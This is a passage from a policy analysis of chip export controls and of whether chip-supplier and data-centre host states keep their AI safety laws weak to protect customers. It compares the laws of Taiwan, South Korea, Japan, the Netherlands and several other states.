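The Trump administration has been less patient. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior commerce official, threatened unilateral action if countries such as the Netherlands and Japan did not comply (van Gerven, 2025, *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*). In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chip-making tools in China. It would require the Commerce Department to impose US controls directly on equipment from any ally that missed the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

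The MATCH Act would cover more deep-ultraviolet machines than the existing rules and would stop ASML from servicing those already in China. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, cites a JPMorgan estimate that the bill would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. Japanese toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face the same pressure.

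The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that a US bill to curb ASML's sales to China goes "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). The foreign ministry objected mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders, and the EU's trade commissioner said that allies should agree on export controls through discussion. But the Netherlands still cooperates with the United States. Sjoerdsma lobbied against the bill in Washington in June, and on the same trip announced that the Netherlands was joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply (IO+, 2026, *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*). In early December the bill's supporters were still trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, and the Dutch cabinet was preparing for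 it to pass.

Lost revenue does not fully explain the Dutch position. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 but only about 20 percent of its expected sales in 2026, and other customers are waiting for machines. ASML's sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter, and its profit more than doubled from a year earlier to €5 billion. If the Dutch cared only about losing Chinese customers, they should now object less. They may instead object to a foreign legislature deciding what a Dutch company can sell. But the bill would also require more than the 2023 deal did, so comparing the two reactions cannot show which explanation is right.

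### Taiwan tightens its controls

Taiwan took longer to pass its own controls. In June 2025 it put Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and the foundry SMIC on an export blacklist, so Taiwanese companies now need government permission to do business with them. By then the US government had been telling Taiwan for years that Huawei was helping China's military, according to the Taipei Times article *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026).

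The blacklist covered named companies, not China as a whole. In June 2026, exporting AI chips to China without authorisation was still not a crime in Taiwan. American law had banned such sales since 2022 unless Washington approved them, but Taiwanese prosecutors could act only if a smuggler had broken another local law. In May 2026, in the first known case of its kind, they detained suspected chip smugglers on a charge of falsifying documents. The suspects had allegedly sent servers to Hong Kong through Japan.

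That June, Taiwanese officials were discussing controls on sales to all customers in China as part of trade talks with the United States. The economy ministry confirmed that the two sides were consulting about advanced chips, and shares in the server makers Gigabyte and Asustek fell by as much as 3.2 and 4.4 percent on the day of the report (The Straits Times, *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China*, 2026). A week later, the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that work on the law had begun but that it needed agreement from the security, science and finance authorities (TechNews 科技新報, *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴，經長：已著手修法會盡快處理*, 2026).

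In October Kung announced that Taiwan would add AI servers and the latest chips to its list of controlled exports. Smugglers would face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both. Kung explained that Taiwan had made "quite some commitments" in its trade agreement with the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Under that agreement the United States had cut its tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15 percent in exchange for, among other things, Taiwanese investment in the American tech industry. Chuang (2026) reported in November, in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, that the ministry also plans to align Taiwan's rules with the US foreign direct product rule.

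Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) quotes a researcher who thinks Taiwan's government should examine each company that Washington listed before 2022 individually, instead of automatically adopting every American designation.

Taiwan's ministry was still drafting the wider controls in early December 2026, according to 蕃新聞's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026). Companies were already reacting to a stricter American draft rule from November. Gigabyte had paused some server orders for Southeast Asia, which accounts for 20 to 25 percent of its server business, while it waited for export licences. It said overall demand had not fallen.

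Fear of China is probably one reason Taiwan took four years longer than the United States to act. When Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused its government of kneeling to the Americans. China also introduced rules in April 2026 for retaliating against foreign sanctions, and Taiwanese economist Wu Chia-hsun warned that Taiwanese engineers working in China could face prosecution or be unable to leave, 蕃新聞 reports. Taiwan's leaders have also been uneasy about using chips to put pressure on other countries, and in 2025 they dropped curbs on exports to South Africa after two days.

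But American law already applied to these sales, which limited the harm the delay did to the United States. A Taiwanese company that already obeyed American law would lose little under a matching Taiwanese law. The planned controls mostly threaten smugglers and companies that fail to check their buyers. Taiwan's case is therefore weak evidence that it would give up much legal business. It is better evidence that the government acts on Washington's wishes, since Kung linked the new controls to a deal with the United States.

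### Japan and South Korea

Japan followed a path similar to the Dutch one. Its controls on chip-making equipment took effect in July 2023, two months before the Dutch licensing rules. They were looser in practice than the American controls. The United States generally presumes it will refuse licences to export restricted chips to China, while Japan reportedly did not plan to apply such a presumption to its equipment. A licence requirement can therefore be close to a ban in one country but much less restrictive in another.

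Japan had already learned how companies can get around export controls. In July 2019 it began to require individual licences for exports of several chip-making chemicals to South Korea. CSIS cites a World Bank analysis which found that Japanese firms moved production of the chemicals to their subsidiaries in South Korea. In this case the suppliers, rather than their customers, moved to avoid an export rule. A chemical plant is much easier to reproduce than ASML's network of suppliers. Japan also lacked an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, which might have let it control what its companies' foreign factories made with Japanese technology.

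In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and applied the rule directly to South Korean companies selling from Korea. It offered a possible exemption if Seoul adopted equivalent controls. Huawei's AI chips depended entirely on Korean memory, according to Rhodium Group. But newspapers had reported the plan six months earlier, so Huawei had time to stockpile memory, as Chinese factories had done with Dutch machines.

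South Korea blocks some business with China by choice. The government has used a law on industrial technology many times to stop companies from transferring know-how to China, even when it saw no direct military risk, because it wanted to protect Korean companies' lead. A supplier state can evidently accept lost sales if the restriction helps its own industry, but most AI safety rules would not provide that benefit.

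### The United States and its own customers

The United States has its own chokepoint in Nvidia's chip designs and does not rely on a stronger ally for protection, so its record shows how a government treats customers when it can decide for itself.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which Rhodium Group calls the most comprehensive American attempt to regulate worldwide access to computing power for AI. It divided countries into three tiers:

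- Eighteen close partners could buy advanced chips without restriction.
- China and other countries under US arms embargoes faced an effective ban.
- All other countries could buy chips up to certain limits, and could get more if the data centre operator met conditions.

A cloud company that wanted to build a large data centre in a middle-tier country could apply for a special authorisation. It had to give the US government a plan for limiting Chinese equipment in its data centres and supply chain, and to report regularly on where its chips were. Large American cloud companies also had to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States. The rule also applied to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models.

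These were strict supply conditions. The rule's designers hoped to tie other countries to American technology before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. But a country that dislikes the conditions has a reason to welcome that alternative. Rhodium Group also criticised the limits, saying they went against market logic in some cases and were likely to become outdated as AI changed.

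The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, the month it was due to take effect. It later relaxed controls on some advanced chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, and put a 25 percent tariff on them, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Congress sought tighter controls through the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. In November 2026 the Commerce Department itself published the draft rule that worried Taiwanese server makers. It would require a licence before export if a chip's designer is based in a country such as China, Malaysia or Singapore.

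Chatham House calls American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and warns that it makes planning hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. The inconsistency also makes it harder for Washington to persuade allies to give up sales. In 2022 it could tell the Dutch that American companies were giving up sales too, but now Nvidia is allowed to sell H200 chips to China while Congress considers stopping ASML from repairing old machines there.

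### Does selling chips keep a rival dependent?

People who favour sales to China usually argue that customers who can buy American chips will build their software around them and buy fewer Chinese ones, which would let the United States keep the revenue and the power to cut supplies later. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made a similar argument about chipmaking machines in October 2026, saying that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers add that servicing their machines lets them see what Chinese factories are doing, and that Chinese engineers would soon replace them if they left.

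The counterargument is that China will build its own chip industry whatever the United States sells. Rhodium Group writes that by early 2025 American policymakers had largely accepted Chinese self-reliance as a given. If they are right, selling chips gives China more computing power without delaying its self-reliance. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose Chinese factories make 20 units of AI chips this year and would make 60 in the fifth year if the United States sold none. Now suppose the United States sells China 50 units a year.

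| Case | Chinese-made, five years | Bought from the US | Total | Chinese output in year five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sales | 200 | 0 | 200 | 60 |
| Sales; Chinese industry grows as fast | 200 | 250 | 450 | 60 |
| Sales; Chinese industry grows half as fast | 150 | 250 | 400 | 40 |

*Invented figures, in units of AI chips.*

Even if sales halve the growth of the Chinese industry, China ends up with twice as many chips after five years. If the United States then stopped selling, China would make 20 fewer units a year than if there had been no sales. That shortfall would take ten years to cancel out China's extra 200 units, although old chips lose value well before then. The strategy also requires that the American government be willing to stop the sales and that Chinese buyers not stockpile first. They stockpiled before both the Dutch controls and the American memory controls.

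The evidence fits the reply fairly well. SMIC reportedly raised the share of usable chips on its production line for Huawei's AI processors from 20 to 40 percent in about a year, while foreign toolmakers could still service its machines. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia H800s, which American companies could legally sell to China until October 2023. In both cases foreign supplies strengthened a competitor that was still working towards independence. Nobody can observe how fast China would have progressed without those supplies.

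Chatham House draws a different lesson from DeepSeek, arguing that developers can respond to a chip shortage by making their models more efficient, so hardware controls alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. This argument does little to show that selling more chips would keep China dependent.

The case for selling chips is stronger when the buyer's country has no chip industry of its own. A Southeast Asian cloud company will not build a rival to Nvidia, but it might buy from Huawei if Huawei had chips to spare. Selling to that company could keep it on American technology for years. Safety conditions are also riskier for a supplier state if its customers have both a strong motive and the means to replace it. China has had both since it lost access to extreme-ultraviolet machines in 2019, and seven years later ASML is still the only company that sells them. Most other customers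 have less money than the Chinese state and would face a condition much milder than a ban.

### Customers against the protecting power

The United States wanted supplier states to stop selling to Chinese customers, who wanted to keep buying. The supplier states did most of what the United States asked, but late and with exceptions. The customers' importance probably helped them get the extra Dutch licences in 2023 and continued servicing, but the controls still applied to them. This counts against the simplest form of the chokepoint argument, which is that a government won't dare upset the companies that buy its country's exports.

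The loss was also smaller than it looks. Chinese buyers could not get the best machines elsewhere, so they bought as many as they could before each deadline and then bought the models that were still legal. As China's share of ASML's sales fell, the AI boom brought the company other customers. No supplier state has yet had to restrict sales to its biggest customers when demand was weak.

The bigger difficulty for AI safety rules is that the main customers would be American. Export controls on China force a supplier to choose between its customers and the power that protects it, whereas a safety condition on American developers could put Taiwan in conflict with both. Dutch and Taiwanese compliance with American demands is little evidence that either state would defy Washington over safety. If anything, it suggests that they would not, especially Taiwan, which has just traded tighter controls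 for lower tariffs.

The supplier states also had less choice than their laws suggest. If the Dutch had refused to require export licences for ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines, ASML would still have needed American permission to sell them to advanced Chinese factories. Refusing would have saved few sales and angered an ally. By contrast, no foreign government is prepared to impose an AI safety rule on ASML's or TSMC's customers if the Netherlands or Taiwan declines to, so a supplier state that rejected such a rule would keep the business.

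## Which AI safety rules have the supplier states adopted?

As of December 2026, the four supplier states' AI laws differ a lot. Developers of the most capable models have legal duties in South Korea and the Netherlands, but none in Taiwan or Japan. If fear of losing chip customers stopped supplier states from regulating AI, we would expect all four to have weak laws.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and President Lai promulgated it on 14 January 2026. Its 20 short articles place almost every duty on the government, which must fund and subsidise AI, open up its data, help workers who lose their jobs to AI, and assess the risks before using AI itself. The Act has no compute threshold and no fines. A company that trained a very large model in Taiwan would not have to test it or report accidents under this law. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that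 the Act, unlike the EU's AI Act, imposes no immediate operational duties on the private sector.

The ministries that supervise each industry are supposed to set companies' duties later. The Ministry of Digital Affairs first had to write a common framework for classifying risks. The other ministries then have until January 2028 to write rules for their own sectors, according to Focus Taiwan. For example, the health ministry would probably write any requirement to test diagnostic software.

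For high-risk uses, the government must also settle who is liable for harm and set up compensation or insurance. Research is exempt from this provision until the developer tests the system in a real setting or offers a product based on it. A laboratory could therefore build a dangerous model without triggering the liability rule, as long as the model stayed inside the laboratory. Under another article, when existing laws conflict, officials should prefer the reading that helps new technology and services reach the market, provided the Act's general principles are met.

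The Ministry of Digital Affairs published the risk framework on 7 July 2026. It lists 20 types of risk, including several that worry people who study frontier models, such as systems that deceive people or acquire resources on their own, agents that exceed their authority, and companies or states that race one another and deploy systems before testing them properly. One of its examples of serious harm is a few suppliers controlling core AI technology, which could leave a country cut off, as other countries fear could happen with Taiwan's chips.

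But the framework is written for ministries. Tseng and Cheng write in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework* that the framework does not directly bind AI applications outside government. A ministry that finds a serious risk can consider requiring prior approval or an outside audit, and can ban a use if the law allows. It must also consider what society would lose by not adopting AI, and take care not to hold back innovation. By 2028, Taiwan could have strict rules in some sectors, or voluntary guidelines in all of them.

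### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It regulates AI-generated content, AI used in sensitive areas such as energy and lending, and "high-performance" AI, its term for the most capable models. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set the threshold for high-performance AI at 10²⁶ calculations over a model's entire training. A company using 20,000 accelerators, each sustaining 500 trillion calculations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold.

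A company above the threshold may have to run a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life and report to the ministry, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the ministry's draft safety notice, which set deadlines for these reports, including seven days after a serious incident. The Act exempts AI used solely for national defence or security.

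DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains that the country's duties for frontier models apply only to a model that meets three tests, one of which is computing power. When the duties took effect in January, the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met all three, according to Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026). Developers have since trained larger models, but the duties cover those models only if they also meet the other two tests. Officials called the duties a world first, although the EU had applied similar ones since August 2025.

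The penalties are also too small to change the plans of a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), and the ministry can impose it only on a company that ignores an order to fix the problem. For at least the first year, the ministry is generally not investigating or fining anyone except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life, according to the US International Trade Administration. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the goal as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium."

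The law still poses a problem for the chokepoint argument because it covers foreign companies. Under the draft decree, a foreign AI company must appoint a representative in South Korea if it meets any of several criteria, such as annual sales of 1 trillion won or a million daily Korean users. The large American developers are the most likely to meet these criteria, and their data centres run largely on memory from SK Hynix and Samsung. South Korea therefore put legal duties on the ultimate buyers of its most valuable export. The duties were light, but a government afraid of these buyers could have left them out.

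Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that in December 2025 the South Korean ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties and offered only a pause in fines. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. Some would make the rules stricter. One, from a group including the conservative Kim Seong-won, would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security or public safety. Another, from a group including Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party, would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. Other bills would loosen the labelling rules.

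The changes South Korea has made mostly promote industry. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes amendments that took effect in July and include a system for identifying AI products that public buyers should consider first. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that in November the president's AI strategy council decided to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except for defence.

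### Japan

Part of Japan's AI promotion law came into force in June 2025 and the rest that September. Its stated purpose is to improve people's lives and develop the national economy. The law's chapters cover general principles, basic policies, a national AI plan and a strategy headquarters in the cabinet. It has no chapter on penalties and no compute threshold.

Companies that use AI in their business must cooperate with government policy, but the law doesn't say what happens if they refuse. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance, but it can't fine a company under this law for releasing an untested model. The law has no research exemption because it imposes hardly any requirements, and research institutions have general responsibilities of their own.

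Japan is about as permissive as Taiwan, except that Taiwan's law sets a deadline for ministries to bring their regulations into line with it, which at least forces them to look at the gaps.

### The Netherlands and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies directly in the Netherlands. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Korean threshold. The 20,000 accelerators in the example above would pass the EU threshold in 12 days. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

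These duties took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that violate them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act exempts models built only for scientific research, and generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

In 2026 the EU delayed part of the law. The Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months (Park, 2026, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*). A 16-month delay moves the main starting date for these rules from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties on developers of the largest models had already begun, so the delay matters much more to employers and hospitals than to frontier developers.

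The Netherlands is the strictest of the four supplier states on paper, but its rules come from the EU, where it has one vote among 27 members. The European Commission supervises the largest models. A Dutch government that wanted to please ASML's customers could not exempt them. It could have opposed the law in Brussels, but it voted for it in 2024, as did all the other members. France, Germany and Italy had pushed hardest for lighter duties on large models in late 2023. France and Germany had young AI developers to protect.

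### Are supplier states looser?

A fair comparison needs rich democracies with capable regulators and no chokepoint of their own. Britain, Canada, Australia and Switzerland fit reasonably well, though Britain's Arm licenses widely used chip designs. Israel and Singapore also lack a general AI law, but their large chip industries make them less useful comparisons. According to Park, Britain leaves AI to existing regulators and adapts the rules to each use. Canada's AI bill expired in January 2025, when parliament was prorogued. Switzerland planned to draft a bill by the end of 2026. ZDNet Korea reported in November that Australia is preparing a law that would require risk assessments and incident reports.

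California and New York are a different kind of comparison because many of the largest buyers of AI chips are based or have large operations there.

| Place | Group | Legal duties on developers of the most capable models | Training threshold | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Supplier | None yet; sector rules due by January 2028 | None | None | January 2026 |
| South Korea | Supplier | Manage risks, protect users, report to the ministry | 10²⁶, plus other tests | About $20,300; on hold for at least a year | January 2026 |
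| Japan | Supplier | General duty to cooperate with government policy | None | None | June 2025 |
| Netherlands (EU law) | Supplier | Test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | 10²⁵ | 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Britain | No chokepoint | No general AI law | None | None | – |
| Canada | No chokepoint | None; bill expired | None | None | – |
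| Australia | No chokepoint | None yet; law in preparation | None | None | – |
| Switzerland | No chokepoint | None yet; bill planned | None | None | – |
| California | US state | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents | 10²⁶ | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York | US state | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents | 10²⁶ | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |

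Two of the four supplier states have binding duties on frontier developers, while none of the four states without a chokepoint does. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the chokepoint argument.

But a comparison of eight states can't show that supplying chips makes a country stricter either. If two strict laws were assigned at random among these states, both would go to suppliers 21 percent of the time, because six of the 28 possible pairs consist of two supplier states. The result also depends on which states are compared. If Denmark replaced Canada, two suppliers and one non-supplier would have strict laws, because Denmark is under the same EU law as the Netherlands. If the Netherlands were excluded because the EU wrote its rules, only South Korea would have a strict law, and a single law assigned at random among the seven remaining states would go to a supplier 43 percent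 of the time.

Counting laws also overstates how much South Korea regulates AI safety. Its duty applied to no model when it began and carried a suspended fine of $20,300, so South Korea is closer to Taiwan's position than it appears in the table. Only one of the four supplier states has duties backed by serious penalties, and that state is bound by EU law.

Denmark and the Netherlands have similar incomes and institutions, and only the Netherlands has ASML, yet the AI Act places identical duties on frontier developers in both. Having ASML did not lead the Netherlands to seek an exemption, and it is hard to see what one could have achieved, since buying a lithography machine does not bring a chipmaker under the Act.

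Taiwan's case fits the security version of the argument better. Of the supplier states, Taiwan relies most on its chips for protection, and it has one of the two loosest laws. But Japan's law is just as loose, even though Japan has a defence treaty with the United States. South Korea also has a treaty, and it chose binding duties. The security explanation would look much stronger if Taiwan's law were the only loose one.

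California's law weakens the idea that chip customers would punish a supplier state for adopting AI safety rules. It binds several of the largest American developers in their home state, and its maximum fine for a single violation is about 49 times South Korea's. California also has a chokepoint, Nvidia's chip designs, and it regulated anyway. New York has begun registering the companies its law will cover, so they will soon have similar duties in two states. Companies that accept such duties at home are unlikely to stop buying Taiwanese chips if Taiwan imposes the same ones.

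### What ministers and legislators said

The stated reasons are mostly about growth. South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* lists "strengthening national competitiveness" among its purposes, alongside protecting human rights and dignity (CSET translation, 2025). The amended text has 17 articles on developing AI and its industry and 10 on ethics and trust (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). When the ministry presented its draft decree, it said it had focused on promotion rather than regulation. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the decree would help make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The government's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028 has the same goal and treats regulatory reform as one of 12 ways to reach it.

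Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister in charge of AI policy, told reporters that start-ups had "their own worries" and promised to help them through a support centre, Jie reports. In an account published by the digital rights network APC, a Korean civic group complained that government and industry had argued that the country should first make its AI companies competitive and could regulate the risks later.

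Park gives a less flattering account of South Korea's law, in which domestic politics produced both its duties and their weakness. The science ministry wanted to extend its authority to AI and cared more about passing a law quickly than about its quality. It also had to win over civic groups and progressive legislators who wanted strong safeguards, so it borrowed the EU's model in a milder form. From about 2025, as other governments moved towards lighter rules and Seoul pursued its top-three goal, the ministry used the decree to narrow the law without asking parliament to change it.

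Park also thinks the ministry did this badly. The original law aimed to protect people affected by AI, such as a job applicant whom a program rejects. The decree shifted protection towards users, who can include the company that runs the program. A large employer that controls how the developer's system works may now be owed protection by the developer, while the applicant gets less protection. This dispute does not involve memory buyers.

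In *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs promises to guide Taiwan "beyond its semiconductor advantage" by combining hardware with software. It presents chips as a strength to build on and AI as the next industry, and does not warn that regulation could drive away Taiwan's chip customers.

The Act's history also makes it unlikely that chip customers were a motive for writing it. *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* (章忠信, 2026) traces the Act to a bill that legislators introduced in May 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT set off the rush for AI chips. Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025) describes a fight over the Act's form. The opposition parties, which had a majority, insisted on naming a lead authority for AI, and the ruling party objected that basic laws traditionally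 don't name one.

Japan gives the plainest official reason for its approach. The first article of its AI law describes AI as a foundation for the country's economic and social development, and the rest of the law follows from that premise.

None of these texts and statements cites the risk of losing chip customers, but a minister who feared upsetting Nvidia might not say so, and the drag that Vogel and Kagan describe mainly keeps laws from being proposed. Some legislator may also have raised the point in committee debates, which run much longer than press releases. But Taiwanese officials speak openly about chips and national security in discussions of trade and diplomacy. If they had thought an AI law could weaken the silicon shield, the passage of the AI Basic Act would have been an obvious time to mention it, so their silence is modest evidence that the idea played little part.

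Ha Jung-woo, the vice-chair of South Korea's AI strategy council, worried that the country, as a customer, could be cut off from foreign AI models. He warned in August 2026 that controls on exporting frontier models could return at any time, and cited an American control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ha wanted South Korea to keep building its own AI for this reason. A country that wants its own developers to catch up has a motive to regulate them lightly, regardless of what it exports.

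Amazon's cloud business, a large buyer of AI hardware, praised the preference for guidance over punishment in South Korea's AI Basic Act as a reference for other countries, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. Its comment was about selling cloud services under Korean law, and Amazon did not link it to where it buys memory.

### Other explanations

Legal tradition explains much of Taiwan's law. PPC Land's *Taiwan drafts AI Basic Act amid chip dominance and regulatory gaps* notes that a Taiwanese basic act normally sets out the government's broad responsibilities and leaves detailed duties to later statutes. On this view, Taiwan has yet to write the detailed part of its AI law. But tradition can't fully explain the law, because parliament could have passed an ordinary statute with fines, and South Korea included company duties in a law it also calls a basic act.

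The lack of home-grown frontier developers could make a government either less or more likely to regulate. Legislators may see little point in a rule for very large models if no domestic company builds them, which would fit the cases of Taiwan and Japan. But a rule that applies only to foreign companies costs residents little, much as in the case where Revesz expects rules to be too strict. South Korea's threshold partly fits this description, because the first model to cross it would probably have been American.

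Governments also copy each other. South Korea took the structure of its law from the EU and the term "high-impact AI" from Canada's failed bill. It cited American practice when it chose a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations over the EU's 10²⁵. It also eased off when other regulators did.

These explanations overlap, and none of them depends on Taiwan making chips. Two coming decisions could help show whether they explain the states' choices better than fear of chip customers does. South Korea must decide when to end its grace period, and whether to enforce the rule against an American developer before a South Korean model reaches the threshold. Taiwan's ministries must write their sector rules by January 2028. If the health and finance ministries write firm rules while the economy ministry, which looks after the chip industry, writes none, that will be the first real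 support for the chokepoint argument in Taiwanese AI law.

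## Do states that host AI data centres face a stronger pull?

A host state's rules can bind every developer that uses its data centres, but a developer that dislikes the rules can train its next model in another country. Host states also compete mostly for future data centres, so a developer can choose another site at little cost. If fear of losing customers keeps any state's AI rules weak, it should therefore do so in host states.

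### What holds a data centre in place

Electricity gives companies the strongest reason to stay, because a company that already has power for its chips could wait years to get it elsewhere. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, cites waits for a grid connection of up to ten years in the Netherlands, five to seven in Britain and under three in Malaysia. On-site gas turbines can shorten the wait, but they cost more to run. Averaged across the two methods, the study's estimate of the time an approved project takes to start operating is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. These estimates leave out any delays from the war in Iran.

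Computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of the cost of building an AI data centre, but it ties the owner to the host country less than that share suggests, because operators replace it every three to six years. Each time, the owner can install the new chips in another country and give up only the building, the cooling and the power connection.

Some computing has to stay near its users because distance adds delay. Data typically takes more than 80 milliseconds to travel between continents and less than 20 within a region, according to measurements cited in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026). That difference matters for live translation or industrial robots. Laws can also keep data in a country. The UAE, for example, generally requires health data to stay there unless the authorities approve a transfer, according to the legal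 publisher Chambers.

Neither tie affects most training runs. A developer can copy its training data and a half-trained model to another site and continue there if it can find enough available chips. It may still have to pay for the capacity it reserved at the old site.

A host has more power over a developer once the data centre is built. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that governments find it easier to regulate and negotiate with a company that has already sunk money into their territory. But developers know this, so they may want promises about future rules before they build.

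### Five host states

| Host state | Large data centres | What it offers | AI safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW campus planned; first 200 MW due in 2026 | Fast power from state utilities; state capital | No dedicated AI law |
| Saudi Arabia | More than 6 GW planned by one company | Land, energy, state capital; possible exemption from Saudi law | Voluntary principles |
| Malaysia | Several hundred MW in the state of Johor by 2025; several GW planned | Tax allowances; faster power connections | Voluntary guidelines from 2024; work on a bill began later |
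| Singapore | More than 1.4 GW in 2024; at least 300 MW to be added | A limited number of places, partly for energy-efficient projects | Voluntary frameworks and testing tools |
| Finland | A few hundred MW by 2025; much more planned | Low-tax energy, fast permits, grid investment | EU AI Act |

The UAE's AI data centre campus would be one of the largest outside the United States. At full size, it could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). The law firm CMS rates the country's regulatory risk for AI as low. Its guide, *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates*, lists general laws that apply to AI, such as a data protection law and a 2018 decree that provides interim licences for testing new technology.

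In June 2026 the UAE announced a federal authority for AI and data that will report to the cabinet. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) notes that the minister for AI and the digital economy will lead it. The same minister will therefore both promote and oversee the industry, which makes strict rules less likely.

Saudi Arabia has gone furthest in offering developers a way around its own laws. It strictly limits sending personal data abroad, but a draft law from April 2025 would let foreign governments and companies run data centres in the kingdom under another country's law. This resembles how tax havens sell their lawmaking power. The arrangement would not always mean looser rules, because a data centre under European law could face stricter duties than one under Saudi law.

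Singapore and Finland fit the hypothesis badly. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much power and land, and it has rationed them since, so eagerness to attract them does not explain why its AI rules are voluntary. Finland wants more data centres but has the strictest AI law of the five.

Finland probably loses little business because of the EU AI Act, since a company that trained a model in Malaysia and sold it in Europe would have the same duties. Copyright law is more likely to affect where developers train models, because it can restrict the copying of training data within a country.

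The four Asian hosts are about as permissive on AI safety as Taiwan and Japan. This gives little support to the prediction that host states would be more permissive than supplier states.

### Did data centres make the Gulf safer?

The Gulf states seem to want protection as well as income from their data centre projects. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42, the company leading the UAE campus. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Saudi Arabia signed a defence agreement and an AI partnership with the United States during the same visit to Washington in November 2025. Both governments have reason to think that the United States would have a stronger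 interest in defending them if American companies had property there, though neither depends on data centres for its security as Taiwan may depend on chips.

The war that began in February 2026 tested this hope. After American and Israeli air strikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at neighbours that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran's state news agency claimed that the military had targeted the Bahrain site for supporting American forces. In April the Iranian armed forces published a video threatening the UAE campus, which is near an air base with American troops.

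The Straits Times reported that by September Emirati officials were revising the plan. They would probably spread most of the campus across the country and were considering air defences and underground buildings. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

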